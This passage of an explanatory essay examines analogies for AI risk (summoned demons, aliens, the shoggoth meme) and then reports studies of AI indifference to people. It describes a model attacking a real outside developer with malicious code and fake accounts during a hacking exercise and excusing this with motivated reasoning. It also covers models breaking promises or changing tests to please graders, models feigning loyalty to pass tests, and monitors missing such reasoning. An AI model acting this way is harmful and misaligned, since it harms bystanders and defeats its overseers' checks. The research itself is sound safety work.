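The magicians in Musk's stories are also more foolish than most AI developers. They want power and trust their pentagrams too much, whereas a developer may have weighed the risk against the prospect of new medicines or against what a rival would do. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, objects to treating the risk as "a roll of the dice". On *This Week* he said that the future forks into different paths, and that the chance of something going wrong is very low on the right ones. His view suits a builder, who can influence what the AI is like, better than a magician, who can only hope that whatever comes through the portal is friendly.

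In the same week Amodei published a letter arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. The summoning analogy allows for this, since a summoner can stop partway through the ritual. People who say the genie is already out of the bottle often mean that it is too late to stop. 360.ru reports that Kirill Dmitriev, the head of Russia's sovereign wealth fund, was sceptical about slowing AI down on the grounds that nobody can put the genie back. In the *Arabian Nights* tale of the fisherman and the genie, which Wiener also discussed, the genie does go back. The fisherman pretends not to believe that such a huge creature ever fitted into such a small jar, the genie climbs in to prove it, and the fisherman puts the lid on.

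### Demons want something from people

Summoning stories begin with somebody deciding whether to call up a powerful being, whereas in the ant comparison the engineers already exist and the ants had no say in that. Summoning stories therefore avoid the objection that ants did not build the engineers, and they are better suited to warning AI companies. Musk has used both analogies, the demon to argue for regulating AI development and the anthill to explain how an AI could destroy people it didn't hate.

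The demon is poorly suited to that second purpose. Demons in stories hate people, lie to them and bargain for their souls. Mephistopheles serves Faust because he wants Faust's soul, so he is not indifferent to what happens to Faust. In the drilling example's terms, a demon's *w* is negative, so it would make an effort to harm even someone who was neither useful to it nor an obstacle. A listener who takes Musk's demon literally will picture the evil robot that Hawking used ants to dispel.

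Douthat's list includes beings with different motives. The golem of Jewish legend is a clay servant that follows orders, and in some versions it runs amok without hating anyone. Fairies are often capricious. The fisherman's genie is malicious by the time he is freed, because after centuries of promising riches to whoever let him out, he lost patience and swore to kill his rescuer instead. The golem and Goethe's broom are better analogies for an AI that is indifferent to humans.

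The demon analogy illustrates one danger that the ant analogy doesn't. An engineer has no reason to pretend to serve the ants, because he needs nothing from them. But a demon trapped in a pentagram needs the magician to let it out, so it has a reason to behave well until then. Similarly, an AI that gave people no weight could behave well only because its developers were still able to retrain it or switch it off.

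### When obedience is no comfort

This is one way to make sense of Douthat's warning about apparent obedience. If a loyal being and a treacherous one would both obey for now, their obedience tells the magician very little. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new system is only pretending to be loyal. A pretender would take care to pass every test, while a loyal system has a 90 per cent chance of passing them all, because it might slip up somewhere. If the system passes them all, the chance that it is pretending is

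0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.11,

or about 11 per cent. The perfect record has made the developer very slightly more suspicious.

Genuine obedience can also be dangerous. The broom floods the house by doing exactly what the apprentice told it to do. A system that always did as it was told could serve a tyrant, and people who got used to handing over their decisions might lose the ability to make them. These harms could occur even if the system were neither demonic nor indifferent to humans.

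Developers have ways to check whether an obedient AI is hiding something, which a magician summoning a demon does not. They can set up tests that a pretender would find hard to recognise, or look for signs of deception in the weights and in the reasoning a model writes down. These methods are imperfect, but they could in principle show that a particular fear was mistaken. If developers could only watch how a system behaves, the fear would be impossible to refute, because a disobedient AI would be considered dangerous and an obedient one would be considered probably deceptive.

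### Who gets the blame

Some critics object to the summoning framing because it can draw attention away from the people who choose to build AI. People may blame the AI as villagers might blame a demon, but an AI system exists because particular companies raised money, bought chips and hired engineers. When Musk told his audience that "we are summoning the demon", the word "we" could also spread the blame to most people, who had no part in the decision to build AI. Musk helped to found OpenAI the following year.

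Geoffrey Hinton speaks of creating AI rather than summoning it. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him in its headline and reports that he also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. Gray likewise describes the aliens that people now fear as "of our own making". Someone who creates a thing is more clearly responsible for what it is like than someone who summons a thing that already existed.

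Klein used the image of summoning effectively to accuse the people building AI. Readers of *Faust* don't see Faust as an innocent bystander. A summoner who knows that he may be calling a demon is more to blame than an engineer whose machine fails in a way he could not have foreseen. Bannon, too, went straight from talking about the demon to talking about the "tech bros". The image obscures the builders' role mainly when a speaker doesn't mention them, as in a headline about an approaching alien species.

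Talk of inevitability excuses AI's builders more than talk of demons does. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable". If that were right, there would be little point in blaming anyone for starting it, though we could still blame them for doing it badly. His later call for companies to slow down assumes that they have some choice, at least about the pace. Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further than critics of the demon metaphor and argues that the AI industry has imposed the whole story of extinction.

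### The charge of magical thinking

Another criticism is that people who talk about demons and spells have stopped thinking about computers. Nathan Schradle argued in "In Algorithms We Trust", a 2020 article in the journal *Zygon*, that current attitudes to AI and quantum computing are a modern form of magical thinking. He didn't mean this only as an insult, because he thought these attitudes showed how badly the usual distinctions between religion, science and magic explain the excitement around new technology.

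The political scientist Henry Farrell has also criticised magical thinking about AI. In a 2025 article in *Science*, he, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that people should think of large AI models as cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. These technologies help people use information that others have gathered, and they can change a society profoundly without being minds, so on this view AI developers are not summoning a being.

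Farrell's comparison helps correct the idea that a model comes from outside human life. But it fits a chatbot that summarises documents better than it fits agents that break into another organisation's computers to try to pass a test, because a printing press doesn't look for ways round an obstacle. An AI could also do damage without being a mind in any deep sense, as long as it could rank outcomes and act on the ranking.

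The charge also misses much of what Klein and Wiener were saying, since neither thought that AI was magic. They were accusing its builders of behaving like magicians, who rely on a formula because it has worked before and don't know why it works. Willison's remark about "Neuromancer" is a harmless example of the same habit. Stated without magic, the warning is that companies are training systems whose behaviour they can't fully predict or control, and that they plan to make these systems much more powerful. Someone who disagrees has to argue about training and testing, because the warning doesn't depend on demons being real.

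However, the language of summoning can lead people to expect things that the plain version doesn't support. A demon is immensely powerful from the moment it arrives, so the analogy leaves out how an AI would get its power. An actual AI system needs chips and electricity, which somebody has to supply, at least at first.

### Writers who believe in demons

Some religious writers take the idea of summoning literally. One is John Daniel Davidson, an editor at the conservative magazine *The Federalist* and the author of *Pagan America* (2024). Blaze Media describes a "spiritual theater" in the conflict over AI, where people debate whether superintelligence will be a benevolent god or an antichrist, and whether today's chatbots are helpful assistants or demonic influences.

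Other religious critics compare AI with magic without saying that AI contains spirits. In *Is AI Magic?*, Phillips starts from J. R. R. Tolkien's view that machines are more closely related to magic than people usually recognise. He argues that many of the same ambitions drive both, such as cheating death, gaining power and imposing one's will on others. Because this claim is about the builders' motives, readers can assess it without believing in demons.

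On the literal reading, a chatbot's disturbing remarks come from a spirit that hates people. Unlike the argument about indifference, this gives no particular reason to expect the remarks to change when developers change the training. In practice, developers can make a model ruder, politer or more deceptive by training it on different examples. A believer could answer that spirits can work through any machine, as some people think they do through a Ouija board, but then no experiment would count for or against the idea.

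The two views also call for different remedies. Someone who expects a demon has no use for better alignment research, because no amount of training would make a demon safe, and would refuse to build a superintelligence even if alignment were solved. Someone who expects an indifferent machine may want companies to stop only until researchers know how to give it better goals. For now, both can support the same restrictions, and Blaze Media remarks that the Vatican and the atheist "rationalists" of Silicon Valley are publicly worried about the same thing.

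## AI described as an alien mind, and the shoggoth image

Comparing AI to an alien suggests indifference more naturally than comparing it to a demon, because a demon wants something from the person who summons it, while an alien might have no interest in people at all. Writers were comparing AI to aliens well before Coxon spoke of summoning an alien species.

### An email from space

In *Human Compatible*, where he compares people to gorillas, Stuart Russell also imagines a superior alien civilisation emailing humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. It gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office. TIME explains this as Russell's picture of people trying to build AI without thinking about the consequences. The joke is about humanity's response, so it would work just as well if the aliens were kind.

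The historian Yuval Noah Harari was more worried about what the aliens would do. *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat* (Taylor, 2023) reports a talk he gave in London that September. He said people would be terrified if he announced that an alien species would arrive in five years. The aliens might be nice and cure cancer, but they would take away people's power to control the world. He thought people were already in this situation, except that the threat was "coming from California". Like the gorilla comparison, this is an argument about dependence, and it applies even if the aliens care about people.

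Harari later put more weight on how hard AI is to predict. La Razón's *Yuval Noah Harari, historiador y experto en tecnología* quotes him as saying that AI becomes less artificial and more alien every year, because nobody can tell what stories, ideas and strategies it will come up with. By November 2026 he was also comparing people to cows. The Romanian article *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI* reports a conversation in which he feared that people would understand a world run by AI as poorly as a cow understands the markets that shape its life.

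In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) try to separate several meanings of "alien". An AI might have an unfamiliar mix of abilities, have goals that people don't share, produce ideas that people were unlikely to think of, or use concepts that no human has. Only the point about goals bears directly on indifference, because a torturer shares most of his victim's concepts, and a creature whose thoughts nobody could follow might still be fond of people.

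OpenAI's chief scientist makes the point about goals in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He writes that because machine intelligence comes from a very different process from human intelligence, "we cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default". This is a weaker claim than that AI will be indifferent to humans. If an alien ship landed, nobody would know whether its crew's *w* was positive, negative or zero. The alien comparison removes one reason to expect an AI to care about people, but to conclude that it won't care, one needs a further argument about the goals engineers are likely to produce.

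### A monster with a smiley face

The best-known picture of AI as an alien is a cartoon of a shoggoth, a monster from the fiction of H. P. Lovecraft. According to Know Your Meme, a Twitter user called @TetraspaceWest posted the earliest known version on 30 December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It shows two many-eyed monsters, which represent GPT-3 before and after OpenAI trained it to be helpful. The second monster looks the same as the first but holds up a small mask with a smiley face.

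The cartoon spread quickly. Lambert's *What’s With the Shoggoths?* recounts that Musk posted a version in February 2023 that got about 72,000 likes before he deleted it. In May the journalist Kevin Roose wrote about it in the New York Times. The Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* reprints the opening of his article, in which Roose notices a strange sticker on an AI executive's laptop and learns that it shows "the most important meme in A.I."

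Shoggoths come from *At the Mountains of Madness*, a short novel that Lovecraft wrote in 1931 and published in 1936. They are vast, shapeless creatures that an older alien race bred as servants. Over time they developed minds of their own and rebelled. Their only voice is an imitation of their former masters' calls.

Shoggoths resemble AI more closely than the cartoon's point requires, since they were made to be useful and learned to speak by copying their makers. But they also rise against their masters, so they are not a good example of indifference. The cartoonist told Roose that they had also been thinking of Lovecraft's most powerful beings, which are dangerous because they don't care about people, not because they dislike them. That describes the cosmic gods of Lovecraft's other stories much better than it describes shoggoths.

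### What the mask stands for

In February 2023, another Twitter user, @anthrupad, redrew the cartoon as a diagram of how developers train a chatbot. The monster stands for pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next word. This produces what developers call a base model, which will continue almost any text. If given the start of a recipe, it writes the rest, and it may well do the same with a racist rant.

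To do this well, the network has to keep track of what people in the text want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The base model they used continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. They use the term "personas" for the characters that a network learns to imitate. A base model can produce a huge number of personas, none of which is obviously its own.

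A base model makes an awkward assistant. Asked "What is the capital of France?", it may reply "What is the capital of Spain?", because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train the model further on examples of good answers, a stage that @anthrupad drew as a small human face on the monster. The smiley mask stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give such answers. After both stages, the chatbot nearly always replies as one courteous character, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant.

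The mask is misleading in one respect: a real mask leaves the face under it unchanged, but later training adjusts the same weights that pretraining set. That change can still be shallow. Researchers have found seemingly meaningless strings of text that get chatbots to help with requests they normally refuse.

The cartoon also conflates two claims about what is under the mask. One is that base models can produce many characters, some of them horrible, which is certainly true. The other, that a single alien being produces those characters for its own purposes, is much less certain. Lambert recounts that in March 2023 a LessWrong user asked why there should be a real shoggoth at all, and not "masks all the way down". The writer Gwern answered that masks don't compute, so something beneath them has to do the acting. The network's weights fit that description, but a system can do a great deal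 of computing without wanting anything.

### Brought up on human writing

The main objection to the alien comparison is that language models learn from human writing, including novels, textbooks, quarrels and love letters, whereas aliens would have a history of their own. The models' concepts therefore start out close to human ones, and their values may too.

Matthew Barnett made this objection in 2024. He expected AIs to be "born directly into our society", where developers would shape them to do jobs that people now do. They would speak human languages, share many human concepts, and work alongside hundreds of millions of people or keep them company. His picture is a good answer to anyone who expects AIs to think in ways nobody can follow. It is a weaker answer to worries about their aims, since a con man also grew up in our society and shares our concepts. But Barnett also expected customers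 to demand AIs they could trust, and progress to come in small steps, so people would have many chances to correct mistakes, though he didn't claim that everything would go well.

Farrell sees AI as a cultural technology, with no mind that could be alien. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare a language model's summary of human writing to a market price, which sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know but loses most of the detail. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants and the workers who rated the chatbot's answers. Farrell and his colleagues suggest that people see a mind in the chatbot because they have always passed on information through invented characters, from Hercules to Peter Rabbit.

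If they are right, it makes little sense to ask how much weight a model gives to anyone. But technologies of this kind can still do harm that nobody intends. The article mentions carbon emissions, which markets may leave out of prices unless governments step in. Cosma Shalizi, one of its four authors, welcomed the cartoon in his blog post *On Shoggothim* (2023). He described language models as recent, minor members of an old family of monsters that simplify and reuse the contents of human minds, and he included the market in that family. An economy that heats the planet makes no choices, so it isn't indifferent in the strict sense, but it might harm people in the same way an indifferent agent would.

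Farrell and colleagues thought language models were no more like agents than library catalogues are. The hacking agents Coxon described fit that account badly, but Farrell and colleagues allowed that future systems might be different.

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject the picture of AI as a separate species. According to Conspicuous Cognition's *AI Sessions #1*, they think AI may transform society but is still a tool, and that it will spread much as electricity and the internet did. Factory owners took decades to make full use of electricity because they had to rebuild their factories around it. If AI spreads as slowly, people will have time to find and fix its faults.

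Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology can accept that it will be indifferent to people and still expect them to keep it under control. A power line is indifferent to the people who live near it, and they are safe because engineers put it out of reach and fitted a switch. The expectation of control is doubtful only if AI becomes capable enough to stop people from switching it off.

### The actress in the bar

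Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the argument from human writing by saying that learning to predict people is different from becoming like them. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, another online supplement to their 2025 book, they imagine an actress who learns to predict what each of the drunks in a particular bar will say. She doesn't get drunk herself, and doing so would make her worse at the job because she might mix up drunk Alice with drunk Carol.

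They accept that people often predict what an angry friend will do by feeling a little of the anger themselves, which works because the two friends have the same kind of brain. A network starts out with nothing like a human brain, so they expect it to find some other method. They conclude that its kind words are a mask over something unknown that "isn't very human-like at all". They think even an AI trained on nothing but the kindest things people have ever said would only be performing, though they admit the performance might make them cry.

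The comparison is persuasive about base models, because a network that can continue both a sermon and a murderer's confession can't have the outlook of both writers. It is less persuasive about chatbots, which developers train further to be one character. An actress's aims differ from her character's because she has a life offstage. A chatbot has no such life, so it is harder to see where a second set of aims would come from. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is up to their opponents to show that the inner actress comes to resemble the part she plays.

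Soares makes another argument in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He says that AIs are grown rather than crafted, so they end up with whatever drives happened to do well in training. Humans evolved a taste for sugar and fat, which kept our ancestors healthy but now leads people to eat junk food like Oreos. Our ancestors would also have had plenty of children whether they cared about reproduction itself or only about things that usually led to it, and the invention of birth control showed that it was the latter. Similarly, a helpful chatbot might care about helping people, or only about something that went along with helping them during training.

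He therefore looks for cases where the two differ. Some chatbots have encouraged users who were becoming psychotic, although the same chatbots, when asked, say that such a person should get some sleep. This is good evidence that training can produce behaviour its developers didn't want, but weaker evidence of an alien drive, because many people also flatter others when they know they shouldn't.

An AI could also be dangerous because it had picked up familiar human aims. Russell told the World Economic Forum in 2023 that people write to win elections or to persuade somebody to marry them, so a network that learns to imitate their writing may acquire such goals. His example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which spent pages trying to convince Roose to leave his wife, even when Roose asked for advice on buying a rake. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* likewise argues that models can learn to pursue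 goals by imitating people who have them.

### One character among many

Research on personas in 2025 and 2026 has given both sides more evidence. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic defend the "persona selection model". On this view, a language model learns to portray many characters during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, so anyone trying to predict what a chatbot will do should ask what the Assistant is like.

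Much of the evidence for the persona selection model comes from odd results that researchers get when they retrain a language model on a narrow task. If they train it to slip security flaws into code, it may also start to say that it wants to harm people or take over the world. The proposed explanation is that training makes the language model act like the sort of character who would write such code, and a malicious character is an obvious candidate. When the training examples ask for insecure code, the language model doesn't become malicious, because writing such code on request is no sign of malice.

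Researchers have also found signs of these characters inside the networks. Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 study of GPT-4o that found a pattern of activity that was stronger in the misaligned versions. The researchers could make a model behave worse or better by turning this pattern up or down. The pattern also appears when the network processes quotations from morally questionable characters, so the bad behaviour seems to draw on villains in the human writing it was trained on.

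The Assistant seems to be more than a costume. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), researchers tested how often the Assistant claimed to have written texts that the same model had written as other characters. The more a character differed from the Assistant, the less often the Assistant claimed its text, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.81 on two measures of difference. The paper concludes that if a model has a self at all, it is the Assistant. The philosophical paper *Where is the Mind?* (2026) also treats the Assistant as a privileged persona, unlike the fleeting roles a model can take on.

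These findings support the view that AIs start out close to humans, but they aren't entirely reassuring. Marks and colleagues expect that if an AI's faults come from human characters, its dangerous behaviour will arise from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. A resentful AI would want to hurt the people it resented, so its *w* would be negative. It would be more like the machines in the *Terminator* films than the AI in Hawking's anthill analogy.

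An AI that talks about making paperclips, the goal in a thought experiment about indifferent AI, may be repeating what humans have written. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". They thought it very unlikely that training had given it such a goal, and suspected that it was drawing on stories about AI.

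### Signs of something behind the mask

In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that models look inhuman in even mildly unusual situations, despite training meant to make them seem normal. Marks and colleagues attribute many such oddities to a lack of skill. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may not know the right temperature. A model that says 9.11 is larger than 9.9 may be making the same kind of mistake, which would not be evidence of hidden aims.

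One of their own experiments is harder to explain in this way. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. On heads, the model would solve a problem about dice, a kind of task it likes, and on tails it would plan the poisoning of a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many versions of the test, the base model typically gave each outcome about the same chance. The Assistant's preferences had affected the user's words, so the network was doing more than writing one character's part, although the preferences were still the Assistant's and were decent.

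Another result counts against the idea that the mask hides a schemer. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file. A shoggoth with plans of its own might have acted on them once the mask was off.

Marks and colleagues accept that future models could be different. Programs have taught themselves to play Go better than any human without seeing any human games, so training by reward can produce goal-directed behaviour that isn't based on human characters. Companies greatly expanded this kind of training for language models in 2025. The researchers didn't find the persona selection model any less useful that year, but they thought it might become less useful later.

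Pachocki is less confident that a model that starts with a good character would keep it. He warns that if developers train a model with apparently well-meaning thoughts hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to adapt those thoughts to whatever achieves the goal. He suspects that this contributed to recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

Researchers may also find human concepts in these networks partly because those are what they look for. To locate deception, for example, they usually start with examples that people consider deceptive. Pierucci and colleagues show mathematically how much this could miss. Every description in a human language is a finite string of symbols, so in principle one could put all possible descriptions in a numbered list. But an infinite set of internal states can be divided in more ways than any numbered list has entries, so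 some of those divisions have no description.

A real network has only finitely many states, and Pierucci and colleagues grant that the argument doesn't show that trained networks use any of these distinctions. They propose looking for them with experiments in which researchers find a pattern inside a network, change it, and measure how the network's behaviour changes, even if they have no word for what the pattern means. If such patterns matter, a monitor that checks only for deception or a desire for power could miss a danger that nobody has named.

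A system could also disregard people without alien concepts or secret plans. Marks and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to keep its users engaged. The network might learn to switch between characters until it found one that kept a particular user talking. Every character could be kind and have no desire to keep the user online, but the mechanism that chose between them would give no weight to whether the user needed sleep.

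## What tests of AI systems show about indifference

Nobody can yet test a superintelligence, but researchers have put current AI systems in situations where a task conflicts with someone's interests. The results are hard to interpret because a system can do the same harm for different reasons. It may not register the person it affects, it may register them but give their interests no weight, or it may give their interests some weight but put something else first.

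### What a test has to separate

To tell these apart, researchers can change what the system knows about the harm, or how large the harm is, and see whether its behaviour changes.

As in the drilling example, a system goes ahead if *B* + *wH* is greater than zero. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to the system (*B* = 10) and does 100 units of harm to a stranger (*H* = −100). If the system goes ahead, *w* must be less than 0.1. If it would still go ahead when the harm was 1,000, *w* must be less than 0.01. Tests like this can't prove that *w* is exactly zero, but they could show that it is too small to protect anyone.

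Good behaviour doesn't prove that *w* is above zero either. A system may behave well because it is avoiding punishment, like the man who could be evicted, because it is following a rule, or because it lacks the means to do harm.

### A stranger in a hacking exercise

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a project run by a software developer unconnected to the exercise, and used fake accounts to pressure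 the developer. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that it caused no real-world harm.

The model had called the people it was attacking "personas", as though AISI had invented them for the exercise. In its first technical report, which Willison quotes, AISI said it was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If the model didn't know they were real, it acted out of ignorance.

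Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, examined that explanation by replaying the incident without an internet connection. An AI agent on a long task periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the code, replaced misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. In some runs they let the model carry on while another program simulated the responses it would get. In others they asked it about the developer.

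After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and fell outside the exercise. But with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in every one of the 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true attack rate could be from about 3 to 31 per cent, but the fall is too large to be due to chance.

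An order therefore had a large effect on the model's behavior, while facts about the victim had no effect. We would expect this from a system that follows instructions and is indifferent to strangers. However, the order also indicated that the attack wasn't the solution the testers intended. A model that cared about people, but trusted its testers not to have it attack anyone real, might have responded the same way.

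The replays also don't rule out that Mythos 5 gave the developer some weight but finishing the exercise outweighed it, because the researchers varied the evidence that the developer was real, not how badly the attack would hurt the developer. If Mythos 5 did give the developer some weight, that weight was small, since it stood to gain only success in a test.

The model's answers also don't show that it was thinking about the developer while it worked. A man putting up a shelf at two in the morning may know the time if you ask him, but not have thought about it. In the replays, the written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in between 11 and 57 per cent of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. Attacking without mentioning the harm falls somewhere between ignorance and indifference, although someone who cared about other people would probably have checked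 whether the work could harm them.

Mythos 5 was the worst of the models, but six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in just three, Mythos 5 and two other Claude models. Even the models that stopped attacking typically left in place what Mythos 5 had already done to the developer. Someone who cared, and had just realised that the target was a real person, might have tried to undo it.

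### Excuses for going ahead

When asked whether the developer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking otherwise. It pointed out that the developer used AI coding tools, but many real developers use them too. It treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model that June. It also argued that the developer couldn't be real because no responsible designer would send it to attack an outsider, but this assumes that the designers wanted the attack.

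Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such arguments and counted how often each model used them. All 15 supported the conclusion that the developer was fake, and the researchers found no clearly invalid arguments for the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 used the arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a simple lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it finish the task. They suspect that training rewarded such conclusions because they led to completed tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this.

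The excuses are some evidence that Mythos 5 was not simply indifferent. A man who doesn't care about his neighbour's sleep has no need to persuade himself that her flat is empty. If the model was making excuses in a similar way, something in it counted against harming real people, perhaps a rule it had learned in training. But the excuses may also have been just a habit of writing acceptable-looking reasons, with no effect on what it did.

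It would make little difference to the developer which was true, because concern that disappears whenever it gets in the way of a task protects nobody. In a study of separate incidents, Anthropic identified both "biased reasoning" and "recklessness", which it defined as a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. Recklessness is close to indifference as defined here. Biased reasoning also makes AI systems harder to supervise. Järviniemi and colleagues report that an Anthropic monitoring system would probably not have flagged one of those incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

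### Two ways to score zero

The same team also tested eight models on 100 invented cybersecurity exercises. Each exercise gave the model a permitted target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers ran each exercise two to five times per model, counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and looked at the reasons models gave for holding back.

| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason given for holding back |
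|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

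Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's score is much less reassuring because it seems to reflect a lack of ability rather than consideration for others, and that could change if the model became more capable. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low for a different reason. In 153 of its 200 runs, it reached the limit of how much text it could handle before the exercise was over.

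Because the researchers put "out of bounds" and "harmful" in a single category, even the better reason doesn't show whether a model gave any weight to the person it could have attacked. A model that held back because of the limits of the exercise might attack the same person if somebody widened those limits, while one that held back because of the harm might still refuse.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 often continued the attack in the replays but rarely or never launched one in the new exercises. This may be because the replays started with an attack already under way. If so, models are more easily led to finish a harmful plan than to start one, and no single rate can describe a model's indifference to strangers.

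Still, the drop in this kind of behaviour from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 is evidence against the idea that capable systems are bound to disregard people. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 within months of Mythos 5. If better training explains the change, a developer can greatly reduce such behaviour without making the model less intelligent.

### Promises kept for the grader

Other experiments test whether a model's good behaviour depends on who is grading it. Developers train models partly by having an automatic grader score their work. A model can learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it thinks the grader will reward. When both lead to the same behaviour, nobody can tell from that behaviour which one the model has learned.

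In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, taught models that the grader and OpenAI's leaders wanted different things. They took several versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leaders insisted on honesty. They trained the other copy on documents that swapped these preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but never how an AI behaved, so the model couldn't imitate an example.

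The researchers had to describe what both the grader and the users wanted. In early trials, they described only one party's wishes, and models tended to assume that the others wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader might therefore have been trying to please its users.

Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by using it. A version from late in training broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from early in training, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers found the same pattern in a test where the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator.

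The late version's honesty resembles the consideration of a man who keeps quiet at night only because his neighbour has influence with the landlord. It kept its promises most of the time when it thought the grader cared about them, but when the grader wanted something else, the wishes of OpenAI's leaders had little effect on what it did.

This is evidence about obedience more than about concern for people's welfare, since a broken promise in a programming exercise hurts hardly anyone. The o3 versions also came from a run without safety training, so OpenAI's customers did not use them. Højmark and colleagues studied only one such run, mostly with short, simple tasks, and admit that other training methods might have different effects.

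Højmark and colleagues did find one kind of training that made models more attentive to the grader. Redwood Research had trained two models in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests by changing them. After this training, the average shift towards the coding style the grader supposedly preferred rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The invented documents had never mentioned cheating, so the models seemed to have learned a general habit of pleasing the grader as well as how to change the tests.

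### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Making a model choose between outcomes is a more direct way to estimate how much weight it gives to people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had them answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times and swapped the order of the options, so a model that always chose "A" would seem to have no preference.

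They then looked for the set of values that best explained the answers. Each outcome *x* gets an average value *μ*(*x*) and a spread *σ*(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ turns the difference into a probability using the normal distribution. If the two outcomes have the same average value, the chance is 50 per cent. If *x* is better by one unit of the combined spread, it is 84 per cent. A model that gave some group of people no weight should therefore choose at random between saving one of them and saving a thousand.

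The largest models were surprisingly consistent, preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* less than 1 per cent of the time. To compare lives, the researchers asked about different numbers of people and fitted a curve, *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*, to the value the model placed on *N* people in each group. They then worked out how many people in one group the model valued as much as a given number in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people.

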